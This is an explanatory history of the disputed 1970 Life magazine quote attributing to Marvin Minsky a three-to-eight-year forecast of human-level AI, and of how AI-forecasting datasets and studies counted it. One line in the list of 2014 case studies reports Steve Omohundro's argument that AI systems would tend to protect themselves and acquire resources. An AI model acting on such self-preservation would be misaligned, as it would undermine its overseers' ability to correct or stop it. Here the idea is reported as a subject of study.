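# The 1970 Minsky quote in Life magazine and its use in AI forecasting

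## What did Life print in 1970, and did Minsky say it?

In its issue of 20 November 1970, the American weekly magazine Life quoted the computer scientist Marvin Minsky as predicting that human-level artificial intelligence (AI), meaning a machine that matches an ordinary person across most mental tasks, was three to eight years away. No such machine appeared in the 1970s. The quote became a stock example of AI hype and was included in datasets of timeline predictions, which are statements that give a date or a span of years for human-level AI. Minsky denied having said it. Whether he said it in one conversation with one reporter is easy to confuse with the separate question of what the prediction would imply about expert forecasting if he did.

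Minsky (1927–2016) was one of the founders of AI research. The IEEE Computer Society's *Marvin Lee Minsky* lists his professorship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1958 and his Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for 1969. He directed the AI group of Project MAC, MIT's large computing research programme, until 1970 and then the university's AI Laboratory. Brad Darrach, who wrote the Life article, was a journalist, not a specialist. The article was mainly about Shakey, which Life spelled "Shaky", a robot at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California. It was an electronics rack on wheels with a television camera and a rangefinder on top, and a large computer elsewhere in the building did its processing. The Computer History Museum's *Shakey* describes it as the first mobile robot to reason about its actions.

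### The prediction in its setting

Darrach's *Meet Shaky, the first electronic person* begins with a demonstration of the robot and introduces Minsky a few paragraphs later, as a polymath who had recently spoken to Darrach "with quiet certitude". Minsky supposedly told him that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Counted from the date of the issue, that means between late 1973 and late 1978. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Greasing a car takes hands and eyes, and office politics takes some grasp of what other people want, so the quote can't easily be read as a forecast of something narrower, such as a strong chess program. The machine would then begin to educate itself. Within a few months it would reach "genius level", and a few months later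 its powers would be "incalculable". On this account, going from average to far beyond human intelligence would take about a year.

Quotations usually stop there, but in the next paragraph Darrach smiles at his own credulity, as if a clever piece of science fiction had fooled him. He then reports that he took Minsky's timetable to other people in the field. Many of them thought it "might be somewhat wishful", and "give us 15 years" was a common reply. That would have put the machine at about 1985, a wait roughly two to five times as long as Minsky's estimate. By Darrach's account, all of them agreed that the machine would come and that it could wipe out war and poverty. He later reports stronger scepticism from engineers who considered talk of computer autonomy "cybernetic hoopla", and from other experts who doubted that circuits would ever capture the finer processes of the mind.

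So even if the article is accurate, Minsky's forecast was among the shortest in his field. But Darrach also reported the "15 years" replies, and he didn't name the people who gave them. Anyone who rejects the Minsky quote because Darrach was unreliable has to be equally wary of those replies.

Darrach also quotes Minsky elsewhere in the article, on the danger of machines that design better machines ("I'm afraid the spiral could get out of control"), on why nobody could simply switch off a computer that ran a country's defences, and on the chance that computers "might decide to keep us as pets". The short timetable makes these warnings more urgent, but it seems inconsistent with some of the more mundane reporting. Darrach notes that Shakey understood about 100 words of written English, and that no program could converse with ease on a broad range of subjects. He writes that Minsky and his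 colleague Seymour Papert had started a two-year "crash attack" on machine learning that same autumn by trying to get a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert told him that it took a page of instructions to convey that Mary did not have her little lamb for lunch. Minsky might still have predicted that a machine would read Shakespeare by 1978, since researchers of the time did expect sudden progress, but it would have been a bold prediction from someone who knew exactly where the work stood.

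### What Darrach can have seen at SRI

Darrach's opening scene is the best test of his reporting because other people were there. In his account, a young scientist types an instruction to push a block off a platform. The robot, Shakey, rolls out of the room and down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looks in at each open door, and finds the platform in the fourth room. The platform is too high for its wheels, so Shakey finds a ramp, pushes it against the platform, nudges it until the gap closes, drives up and shoves the block off. Darrach writes as an eyewitness and reports getting gooseflesh.

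Bertram Raphael, one of the heads of the Shakey project, contradicted him. Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past AI forecasts by Luke Muehlhauser for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reproduces Raphael's account from Pamela McCorduck's history of the field. Raphael told McCorduck that Darrach's apparent sincerity had fooled the team. He said they were switching computer systems throughout the visit and "never demonstrated anything for him", and that many of the direct quotations in the article were "imaginary or completely out of context".

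Raphael had a grievance, but the project's chronology fits his story. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Shakey*, a retrospective written partly by the robot's builders, say the team moved from its first computer to a more powerful one in 1970 and completely rewrote much of the software at around the same time. According to Raphael's own 1976 book, excerpted by the robot-history website Cyberneticzoo in *1967 – "Shakey"*, the first version of the system was finished late in 1969 and the second by the end of 1971. A reporter who visited between the two versions could well have found the robot out of service.

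The feat itself seems to have been real. Cyberneticzoo carries four SRI photographs of the ramp-and-box task dated 7 October 1969, thirteen months before the article. In the accompanying description, the robot is told to push a box off a platform, finds that it can't reach the box from the floor, fetches a ramp and rolls up it. Darrach describes almost the same sequence. The scientist in his article also explains that the robot guides itself by watching the baseboards, and Kuipers and colleagues confirm that Shakey used dark baseboards to correct its estimate of its own position. Darrach must have got good information somewhere, perhaps from these photographs, a film or a long conversation in the lab.

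Darrach seems to have added his own presence and the robot's speed to the account. Edward Feigenbaum, a contributor to the same retrospective, remembers a robot that worked "slowly and laboriously", and guesses that it probably never covered one kilometre in its whole experimental life. At the four miles an hour Darrach gives, it would have covered that distance in under ten minutes. Darrach also writes that Shakey, with the right devices and some advance programming, could roam the moon for months without any instructions from Earth. Muehlhauser calls this an absurd exaggeration, and cites the historian Daniel Crevier's remark that Shakey could barely manage straight corridors.

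The article also contains plain mistakes. It calls Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, "Ronald Turing", and it gets the robot's name wrong throughout. It gives Minsky's age as 42, although he had turned 43 in August (the figure was right if he and Darrach talked before his birthday). These errors are evidence of haste and poor checking, but a careless reporter can still take down a sentence correctly. The opening scene matters far more. If Raphael's account is true, Darrach described in the first person, with dialogue, an event he had not witnessed, and a writer who does that may also invent a quotation.

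The scene also suggests that Darrach started from something true and dramatised it. By analogy, the Minsky quote might be a real remark that he exaggerated and stripped of its conditions and jokes, rather than an invention. Raphael's wording is consistent with either. But Raphael worked in California and Minsky in Massachusetts, and nothing in Raphael's statement suggests that he was present when Darrach and Minsky spoke. Peter Hart, another member of the team, was less harsh than Raphael, writing in the 2017 retrospective only that Darrach "seemed to hyperventilate a bit".

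### The denials

Minsky's denial survives in other people's books. The contents pages of McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* already attribute Shakey's fame to "scurrilous publicity", and in the later edition that Muehlhauser quotes, McCorduck reports that AI researchers felt they were the victims of "outright lies". She writes that Minsky was so upset that he produced "a long rebuttal and denial of quotations attributed to him". Crevier wrote in 1993 that Minsky vehemently denied the "three to eight years" statement as soon as he saw it in print, and issued a letter against the article. Crevier may have relied on McCorduck for some of this, so the two books are not necessarily independent evidence. McCorduck also refers to "quotations" in the plural. If Minsky disowned several, the line about pets may be no more reliable than the timetable.

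The only denial in Minsky's own words appears in *HAL's Legacy*, a collection about the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that MIT Press released in October 1996. In an interview in the book, Minsky told its editor, David Stork, that the quotation was "made up". This did little to stop people from repeating the quote, and in January 1997 the Los Angeles Times printed it as something that Minsky "told Life magazine".

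Minsky had several reasons to deny the quote. The timetable embarrassed him in front of colleagues as soon as it appeared, and by 1996 it was plainly wrong. According to the article, he also complained that the Pentagon, which Darrach says paid for most AI research, did not understand the danger it was getting into. No laboratory director would want that printed in Life. Raphael and his colleagues had a robot to defend against ridicule. These motives don't make the denials false. If McCorduck and Crevier are right about the timing, Minsky objected in 1970 or soon after, years before anyone could say that the prediction had failed. That makes his denial more credible, since embarrassed forecasters more often wait until the deadline has passed to claim they were misquoted.

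In the same interview, Minsky said that around 1970 he had been a realist of the kind summed up by his fellow AI pioneer John McCarthy, who joked that with hard work there would be an intelligent system in "four to four hundred years". The earliest use of that line by Minsky that Muehlhauser could find was in a 1981 article. For McCarthy, the earliest version he found was from 1977, when McCarthy told a reporter that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that he thought it would take "five to 500 years". In 1978 McCarthy gave the same range for domestic robots. The histories Muehlhauser read agree that by then most of the field had learned how hard the problem was. Minsky may have held this view in 1970, or he may have projected a later, more comfortable view backwards. The low end of "four to four hundred" falls inside "three to eight",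 so a reporter who heard a wide range and kept only the exciting end would have ended up close to what Life printed, though there is no evidence that this happened.

### What Minsky had already said

Minsky was certainly an optimist, as his undisputed statements from the 1960s show. In 1961, at the age of 33, he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". In a panel discussion that year, he said it was still possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas if it only had more memory. In 1967, he wrote under his own name that he was convinced that "within a generation" few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's reach, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

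The 1967 statement is the best evidence on either side, and it fits neither Darrach's account nor Minsky's well. A generation is commonly 25 or 30 years, which points to the 1990s. To reach the Life timetable, Minsky would have had to cut his estimate to a fraction of that within three years, and there is no obvious reason for this in his known work from those years. But someone who thought the answer might be four years or four hundred would not write "I am convinced". Minsky's recorded statements from the 1960s show little of either the realism he remembered in the 1990s or the recklessness Darrach attributed to him.

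A few signs suggest that Minsky talked more cautiously than the Life quote implies. In 1967 the trade magazine Electronics reported that he generally avoided the word "robot" because of its sensational science-fiction associations, and preferred to call his machine a visually controlled manipulator. This is minor evidence, but it predates the dispute. In a much later interview with Web of Stories, a collection of recorded reminiscences, Minsky recalled telling the makers of *2001* that computers in that year would speak nicely but probably not understand much of what they said. If he did say so in the 1960s, he can hardly have expected a machine to read Shakespeare by 1978. But he told the story after the year 2001, and pointed out that he had been right.

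The rest of the quote, about the machine educating itself to genius and beyond, resembles what others were saying at the time. The British mathematician I. J. Good had written since 1959 about an "explosion" that would follow once machines could design better machines, and Darrach attributes much the same reasoning to the Project MAC group as a whole. It would not have been strange for Minsky to say it too. The quote's dates are more unusual. Good, whose expectations were among the most dramatic in print, guessed in 1962 that his ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978, but by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

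### What would settle it

The wording of the Minsky quote is therefore unverified. Darrach and Minsky gave conflicting accounts, and Darrach's conduct at SRI gives good reason to doubt his. Minsky's earlier optimism makes it plausible that he said something hopeful and Darrach made it stronger. This is perhaps the most likely explanation, but it is a guess, since no record of their conversation has come to light.

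The most useful missing document is Minsky's rebuttal. In 2016 Muehlhauser listed as an open question whether anyone still had a copy and what was in it. The question is still on the website of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and no copy seems to have surfaced as of December 2026, which is weak evidence that none exists. Natural places to look include Life's letters pages from the weeks after the article, the 1970–71 newsletters of SIGART (the AI interest group of the main American computing society), and Minsky's own papers.

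A copy would establish when Minsky objected and to what. He may have denied the number of years, the whole paragraph, or only the way Darrach had combined separate remarks. But the copy would still give only Minsky's account. Showing what he said to Darrach would require evidence from Darrach or Life, such as Darrach's notes, a tape, or a record of how Life's editors checked the quotation before they printed it.

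## How did the quote become a stock example of AI hype?

The first historians to write about Darrach's article, Pamela McCorduck (whose book first came out in 1979) and Daniel Crevier (in 1993), both reported that Minsky rejected the quote. Journalists were less careful, and the Los Angeles Times left out his denial in 1997. By 2016, Muehlhauser was describing the article as a commonly cited source of early AI hype.

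### Later retellings

Gary Smith, a professor at Pomona College, opened his article "Chatbots: Still Dumb After All These Years" with the quote. Mind Matters, a website that often criticises claims about AI, published the article on 3 January 2022. Smith introduces Minsky as a Turing Award winner, gives the prediction and adds, "Fifty-two years later, we're still waiting." He doesn't mention Life, Darrach or the dispute in his opening, so a reader would assume that Minsky had made the forecast in a paper or a lecture. The article was the site's sixth most-read of the year, and the editors reran it that December, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Smith argues that algorithms find statistical patterns without knowing what the patterns mean. His argument doesn't depend on the quote, since a missed deadline in the 1970s is no evidence about the chatbots of 2022.

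Many other people probably meet the quote on Wikipedia. In December 2026, its article on the history of AI listed the quote last among four predictions by the first generation of AI researchers. The list starts in 1958 with Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, who expected a computer to become world chess champion and to prove an important new theorem within ten years. Simon's forecast that machines would do "any work a man can do" within twenty years and Minsky's 1967 statement about a generation come next. Simon, Newell and Minsky published those three under their own names. The 1970 prediction is the most striking of the four because it sets by far the nearest date for human-level AI, but it also has the weakest evidence because it is the only one that comes from a reporter. Readers can't see this difference from the list, since every entry gives just a year, a name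 and a quotation.

Wikipedia mentions the dispute in an endnote: "Minsky strongly believes he was misquoted." This is milder than Minsky's own denial. He told Stork that the quotation was made up, whereas someone who was misquoted may have said something similar. Anyone who copies the list into a talk or an article can also easily omit the note.

Other writers have changed the words. An article about the disappointments of AI in the history magazine American Heritage (2001) omits the "three to eight years" line. It gives a shortened version of Minsky's 1967 statement, then says he was "cocky enough to add" that "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets." The article gives no source for the addition, which looks like a garbled version of the remark in Darrach's article that computers "might decide to keep us as pets". If so, someone moved the remark back three years and turned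 a speculation into a forecast with a deadline of 1977. That date falls inside the range that Life printed, so the new version may combine two of Darrach's quotations.

Minsky may have said something similar in 1967 as well, but the 2001 version is a step further from anything he is known to have said. It also makes a better story, because a bolder early statement makes the later retreat look larger. American Heritage goes on to quote Minsky "admitting" in 1982 that AI was among the hardest problems science had ever taken on, and asks how the field had retreated so far.

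### Simon's "any work that a man can do"

According to the same article, Simon promised that machines would do any human work "by 1985". In the original, which Muehlhauser dates to 1960, Simon wrote that machines would be capable of this "within twenty years", which gives 1980. Counting from 1965, the year in Wikipedia's list, gives 1985. This is a small error compared with the pets line, and people dispute what Simon meant by the sentence, not whether he wrote it.

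Simon was discussing which jobs people would still have in twenty years. He based his answer on comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should do the work at which it is relatively best. He wrote that machines would be technologically able to do any work a man could do, but that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that call for flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. They would do somewhat less of an organisation's daily work and somewhat more maintenance of the system that did it. Muehlhauser thinks that in this context it isn't so clear that Simon was predicting human-level AI.

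That reading is only partly convincing. People can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at every job, because total output is highest when machines do the work where their lead is largest. Simon could therefore expect people to go on driving bulldozers and still mean literally that machines would be able to do it. The context matters more for understanding the society he predicted. Quoted alone, the sentence suggests a world without human workers by 1980, but Simon was describing one in which people still had plenty to do. With the Minsky quote, by contrast, the prediction is clear enough but the wording is in doubt.

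Muehlhauser found that the hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate it by relying on its most famous quotations. There is plenty of better evidence for it. In a 1957 talk, Simon said that the world already had machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. His ten-year forecast for chess, from the same talk, was wrong by thirty years, as IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Moravec was writing 25 years afterwards, but if he is right, one of the most serious people in the field had a timetable not much longer than the one in Life.

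Early researchers had reasons for some of this optimism. Many believed that great chess playing contained the essence of human thought, so a program that mastered chess would be most of the way to general intelligence. Some also expected to learn fairly quickly how people think, and then to write programs that think the same way.

Others at the time were more cautious. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who would later direct much of the Pentagon's spending on computing, reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. He allowed 15 years before then for people and computers to work as partners, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer from any that then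 existed. In the first survey of the field, in 1972, about three quarters of respondents put human-level AI more than 20 years away, so the Minsky quote, whoever composed it, is a poor guide to what they believed.

### Did the boast bring on the AI winter?

In many accounts of the 1970s, AI researchers promised thinking machines, failed to deliver them, and lost their funding. This began what later writers call the first AI winter, a period of reduced funding and interest. The Minsky quote works well as an example of the promise, but the dates don't fit the story neatly.

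Some of the setbacks came before the article. In 1966 a committee of seven scientists under John R. Pierce reported to the US government that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The government, which had spent about $20 million on machine translation, then cancelled its funding for translation projects. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which pushed the Pentagon's research agency, later called DARPA, away from basic research and towards projects with a military purpose. DARPA was the main sponsor of the large American AI laboratories, so this alone would have tightened their budgets. Minsky himself contributed to the decline of neural network research that year by publishing *Perceptrons* with Seymour Papert. The book proved limits on what simple neural networks could do, and funding for neural network research dwindled afterwards.

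The next setback came in Britain, where the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI in 1972 and published his report the following year. Lighthill found that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised". One of his main reasons was the combinatorial explosion. The number of possibilities a program has to search grows so quickly with the size of a problem that methods that work on toy examples fail on real ones. According to a textbook account that Muehlhauser quotes, the government then ended support for AI research in all but two universities.

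DARPA reduced its AI funding at about the same time. In one case, it believed that a team at Carnegie Mellon University had promised a system that would respond to a pilot's spoken commands, but the team's program could recognise speech only if the words came in a particular order. In 1974 DARPA cancelled the team's contract, which was worth $3 million a year.

The period Minsky predicted did not begin until late 1973. Lighthill had finished his report in the summer of 1972, and DARPA was cutting funding when the period had barely begun, before anyone could say that the prediction had failed. Its failure therefore can't have caused the first AI winter, though the quote might still have done harm by raising expectations or making the field look ridiculous.

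There is also no evidence that the boast contributed to the funding cuts. Historians don't list Darrach's article among the reasons for them, and no funder is known to have cited it in a document. People at DARPA could still have read the article and been influenced by it without leaving a record. It is also not known whether any critic in the 1970s used the article. The natural place to look is *What Computers Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1972 attack on AI. A citation there would show that the quote was circulating early, but not that it affected funding, and Dreyfus had made his main case in 1965, five years before the article appeared. On present evidence, the quote only illustrates the optimism of the time, and even its wording is in doubt.

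Exaggeration probably did matter, though in a less public form. Moravec told Crevier that researchers had promised DARPA far too much and delivered less. They then felt they couldn't promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more. He also said that some at DARPA wanted to teach them a lesson. Unlike a magazine remark about Shakespeare and office politics, these were promises about particular systems, made to the people paying for them, and a programme manager could check them within a few years.

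Funding shortages may also have caused some of the hype that people now blame for them. Patrick Winston of MIT told Fortune in 1982 that AI researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" when money was hard to get.

The 1970s may not have been a winter for the field as a whole. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who worked on Shakey and later wrote a history of the subject, called the decade from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". He accepted that the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report had hurt basic research, but thought the promise of applications had kept total funding up. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further and denies that there was any AI winter in the 1970s. He points out that membership of SIGART, the AI interest group, grew from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978.

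Those are almost exactly the years in which the prediction in the Minsky quote was due to come true and didn't. Membership of an interest group is a rough measure, since it counts people who wanted the newsletter, not laboratory funding. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public had given up on AI because the machines hadn't arrived. The cuts seem to have fallen on a few large laboratories while the number of people interested in the subject kept rising. Danny Hillis, later a well-known computer designer, found "explosive growth" when he visited Minsky's old laboratory as a first-year student in 1974. By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems were "looking more difficult", because methods that worked in simple demonstrations didn't work on larger tasks.

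The term "AI winter" dates only from 1984, when the researcher Drew McDermott opened a panel discussion by warning that expectations had again risen too high. He wanted the field to prevent a winter by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". The excitement at the time was about expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task such as configuring computer orders. Muehlhauser found little sign that the excitement extended to human-level AI. One collection of published forecasts he examined has only three from 1971 to 1992, all based on trends in computer power. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, nine years after the deadline in the Minsky quote had passed.

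The senior researchers on the 1984 panel urged their colleagues to remember the field's earlier predictions, so AI researchers were using old forecasts as a warning before the quote became popular with journalists. By 1984, Minsky had sided with the sceptics. Fortune reported that year that he and fellow researcher Roger Schank considered expert systems largely 20-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

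## How was the quote counted in studies of AI predictions?

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, examined what people had predicted about AI since 1950. Their paper, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, begins with the range of confident forecasts, from AI being impossible to its being "just around the corner", citing "Darrach 1970" for the latter. It never mentions Minsky, so readers have to look up Darrach's article to find out whose prediction it reported.

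Darrach also appears in their data, where a misread label put him among the experts.

### From the magazine to the spreadsheet

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled what is now known as the MIRI dataset for the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. Luke Muehlhauser commissioned the work. Wang and Potter defined "prediction" broadly and collected 257, including philosophical claims such as the claim that computers can't think because they don't have bodies. Only 95 gave a time for human-level AI, and even these needed interpretation. Armstrong (2012), in *AI timeline predictions*, wrote that they "could be construed" as timelines and stressed the word "construed".

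Armstrong turned each statement into a single year so that they could be compared, and *AI timeline prediction data* lists his rules. For a range, he took the midpoint and rounded it down. If a forecaster gave a year a 50% chance, he used that year, and for a survey he used the median expert's answer. He had to use his judgement for phrases such as "within thirty years", which can mean a range or an end date. He encouraged other people to make their own estimates and released a copy of the data without his numbers so that they could.

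Minsky's forecast of three to eight years from 1970 gives a range of 1973 to 1978. The midpoint rule turns this into 1975.5, which rounds down to 1975, five years after the article. Armstrong's spreadsheet may not contain that figure, because he could have used the "15 years" that other researchers gave Darrach, which leads to 1985. But "just around the corner" fits the shorter forecast better.

Minsky's published statement of 1967 is much harder to code than the Life quote, which has two definite numbers. "Within a generation" gives a year between 1992 and 1997 if it is read as an end date, but a midpoint between 1979 and 1982 if it is read as a range starting in 1967. The choice moves his forecast by 13 to 15 years, about three times the width of the range in Life. The coding rules don't test whether the numbers in the Life quote are genuine.

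Muehlhauser notes in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* that the compilers put together much of the dataset without access to primary sources, and that he often found discrepancies between primary and secondary sources. Armstrong and Sotala's reference to Darrach has a small discrepancy of this kind, giving the title as "Meet Shakey" instead of "Meet Shaky". They may have corrected the spelling themselves, or copied the reference from another writer who had.

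### How typical is the quote?

Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 predictions they classed as expert with 33 they classed as non-expert. In the expert group, 21 predictions (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 (39%) in the non-expert group. Because the two groups were so similar, Armstrong and Sotala saw no sign that expertise improved timeline predictions.

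For a prediction made in 1970, that band runs from 1986 to 1995. The Minsky quote falls well short of it, since its upper limit of eight years is half the band's lower limit of 16. The "15 years" of Darrach's other informants misses the band by one year, and the 1967 statement, read as an end date, lands at the band's upper edge or a little beyond. So the most famous failed prediction in AI doesn't fit the pattern Armstrong and Sotala found, and is a poor example of AI always being twenty years away.

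Minsky's prediction also doesn't fit the "Maes-Garreau law", the other popular theory Armstrong and Sotala tested. According to this theory, people predict that AI will arrive towards the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala found that only 12 of 55 predictions (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Minsky was 43 when the article appeared, so a machine in 1975 would have come decades before his expected death.

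By 2012, the dates of 15 predictions had passed. Darrach's entry must be among them, whether Armstrong coded it as 1975 or 1985, so one of the 15 recorded failures is probably a quotation that Minsky disowned. Armstrong and Sotala thought the graph of failed predictions had an "uncanny similarity" to the graphs for experts and non-experts, with the same preference for dates around twenty years away, so a five-year forecast is unusual even among the failures.

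### The 2014 case studies

Two years later, Armstrong and Sotala repeated these results in a longer paper with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). They also studied five well-known predictions in detail, but the Minsky quote isn't one of them. They cite Darrach only in an opening sentence taken almost unchanged from the 2012 paper. This time their reference list places his article in "Reflections of the Future" instead of Life. The list also includes McCorduck's and Crevier's histories, which both report Minsky's denial, but they don't mention the dispute where they cite the article.

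The five predictions they chose were:

- the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which introduced the term "artificial intelligence";
- Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI from 1965;
- the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment against the idea that running a program amounts to understanding;
- the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*;
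- Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves and acquire resources.

All five authors or groups of authors published their views under their own names, and most of them were not predicting a date.

Minsky does appear in the paper, as one of the four organisers of the Dartmouth conference. They had said that ten men working for two months could make "a significant advance" on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or form abstractions. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that this was badly wrong but would have looked reliable in 1955, because the organisers knew computers well, broke the problem into parts and could point to earlier successes. This kind of assessment depends on the reasons given for a prediction, and Darrach reports Minsky's timetable without any, so there would have been little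 to analyse.

The Dartmouth case study also recommends judging a forecast by what the forecaster wrote at the time and ignoring later justifications, since people misremember their failed predictions as better than they were. By that standard, Minsky's claim in the 1990s that he had been a realist in 1970 should count for little. But the standard assumes that the forecaster wrote the prediction, and a reporter wrote this one.

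### A journalist among the experts

In May 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a mistake. The public spreadsheet had eight columns recording how each forecaster had arrived at the prediction, under headings such as "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority", but it didn't classify the forecasters as experts or non-experts.

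Grace understood "expert authority" to mean either that an expert had relied on intuition without giving further reasons, or that a non-expert had relied on the judgement of experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read it as "is an expert". The label was on 62 predictions and missing from 33, the same numbers as in the paper's two groups. Both authors agreed that the finding was based on an error, and Sotala suggested that this misreading had caused it.

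Grace lists Darrach among the people placed in the wrong group. The label fits his entry, since he was passing on a forecast he attributed to a leading researcher. But it doesn't make him an expert, and Armstrong had described the non-experts in his blog post as "journalists, writers and such". The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter were put among the non-experts. Five people, including Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good, were in both groups because the label applied to some of their predictions but not others.

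If Minsky made the prediction, Darrach's entry belongs in the expert group, where it was put by mistake. If Darrach, a journalist, invented it, the entry belongs in the non-expert group. Moving it there would hardly change the statistics: 21 of 61 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 34 non-expert predictions (38%) would fall in the band from 16 to 25 years. The number of dubious entries was a larger problem. Grace counted about ten that were obviously dubious and about 30 that were dubious for other reasons, and she thought the result was no longer good evidence about experts.

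By then the finding had spread. *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser 2015) had quoted a list of common complaints about AI forecasts, including one about "experts and novices". In July 2016, two months after Grace's post, Muehlhauser replaced that phrase with an ellipsis.

Grace didn't have time to redo the analysis, but she published a partial replacement by Armstrong. He divided the forecasters into researchers who work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a modern term for human-level AI), other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else.

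| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years away. These shares aren't directly comparable with the earlier 34% and 39%, because this band starts at 10 years instead of 16. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The 13% for "others" is probably a single prediction, since AI Impacts counted only nine in that group. He still saw a clear preference for the 10-to-25-year band in every group except "others". The Minsky quote, at five years, falls outside this wider band as well.

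### The edited dataset and its six early predictions

AI Impacts had started to clean up the data before Grace reported the error. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a version with 65 predictions instead of 95. The editors removed duplicates, entries that weren't about general AI, and some data that seemed to come from a biased search. They also removed survey results, because the original dataset had treated the combined answers of many people as one prediction. If someone had made several predictions less than ten years apart, the editors removed some of them. They also added some predictions that Wang and Potter had missed.

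They also used two dates where Armstrong used one. The "maximum improbable year", or maxIY, is the latest year for which a statement implies that human-level AI is less likely than not. The "minimum probable year", or minPY, is the earliest year for which it implies that AI is more likely than not. A forecast of AI "in about 2045" gives 2045 for both. A statement that AI won't be here by 2080 gives a maxIY of 2080 and no minPY. Read naturally, "from three to eight years" would give a maxIY of 1973 and a minPY of 1978, which keeps the range that Armstrong's midpoint discards. For the whole dataset, the median maxIY is 2033 and the median minPY is 2037, compared with a median of 2030 by Armstrong's method.

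In AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, all six predictions from before 1980 put human-level AI less than 30 years ahead. The median for the dataset is 30 years. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, each prediction would have had an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would have been (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64 (about 1.6%). This assumes that the six were independent. They probably weren't in such a small field (Minsky said in 1961 that he believed Simon shared his optimism), so the real chance was somewhat higher.

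The Minsky quote may not be one of the six. The original dataset listed it under the name of the journalist, Darrach. Muehlhauser, who sorted the edited version into categories, counted five pre-1971 forecasts by "the earliest AI scientists". Of the three forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two are by Moravec and one is by the AI scientist David Waltz. One of Moravec's probably dates from the 1970s, which would make six forecasts before 1980, all by AI scientists. So either AI Impacts deleted Darrach's entry, or someone counted it as Minsky's. The last sheet of the edited spreadsheet, which lists the deleted entries and explains most of them, should show whether Darrach's was deleted.

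If the quote is among the six, removing it because of the doubts about its wording would leave five predictions. The chance of all five falling below the median is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. However, Minsky's 1967 statement might then replace it. AI Impacts' rule against repeated predictions would normally allow only one of his statements from 1961, 1967 and 1970, because they all fall within ten years. At 25 to 30 years, the 1967 statement could still fall just below the median, which would return the figure to 1.6%.

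Including Alan Turing would make more difference. In 1950 he predicted that by 2000 machines would pass for human about 30% of the time, and Armstrong and Sotala use this as their first example of an AI forecast. His prediction can't be among the six, because it was for 50 years ahead. AI Impacts may have had good reason to leave it out, since a machine could fool some judges some of the time without having human-level intelligence. With Turing included, six of seven early predictions would fall below the median, and the chance of a result at least that lopsided is about 6%.

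AI Impacts also compared the six predictions with the 1972 survey of computer scientists. The survey's 63 respondents gave a median answer of 50 years, longer than in most surveys since 2005. The survey apparently offered no choices between 20 and 50 years, so the median is approximate. But the survey covers ten times as many people as the six public predictions, and AI Impacts took it as substantial evidence that researchers in the early 1970s were not much more optimistic than their successors.

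## Does the quote show that expert timelines cannot be trusted?

If Minsky did say it, one of the best-informed people in AI gave a date for human-level AI that was wrong by decades. The colleagues who thought his timetable was wishful reportedly predicted 15 years, which meant 1985 and was also too early. A sceptic can fairly ask why anyone should believe the dates that today's leading researchers give.

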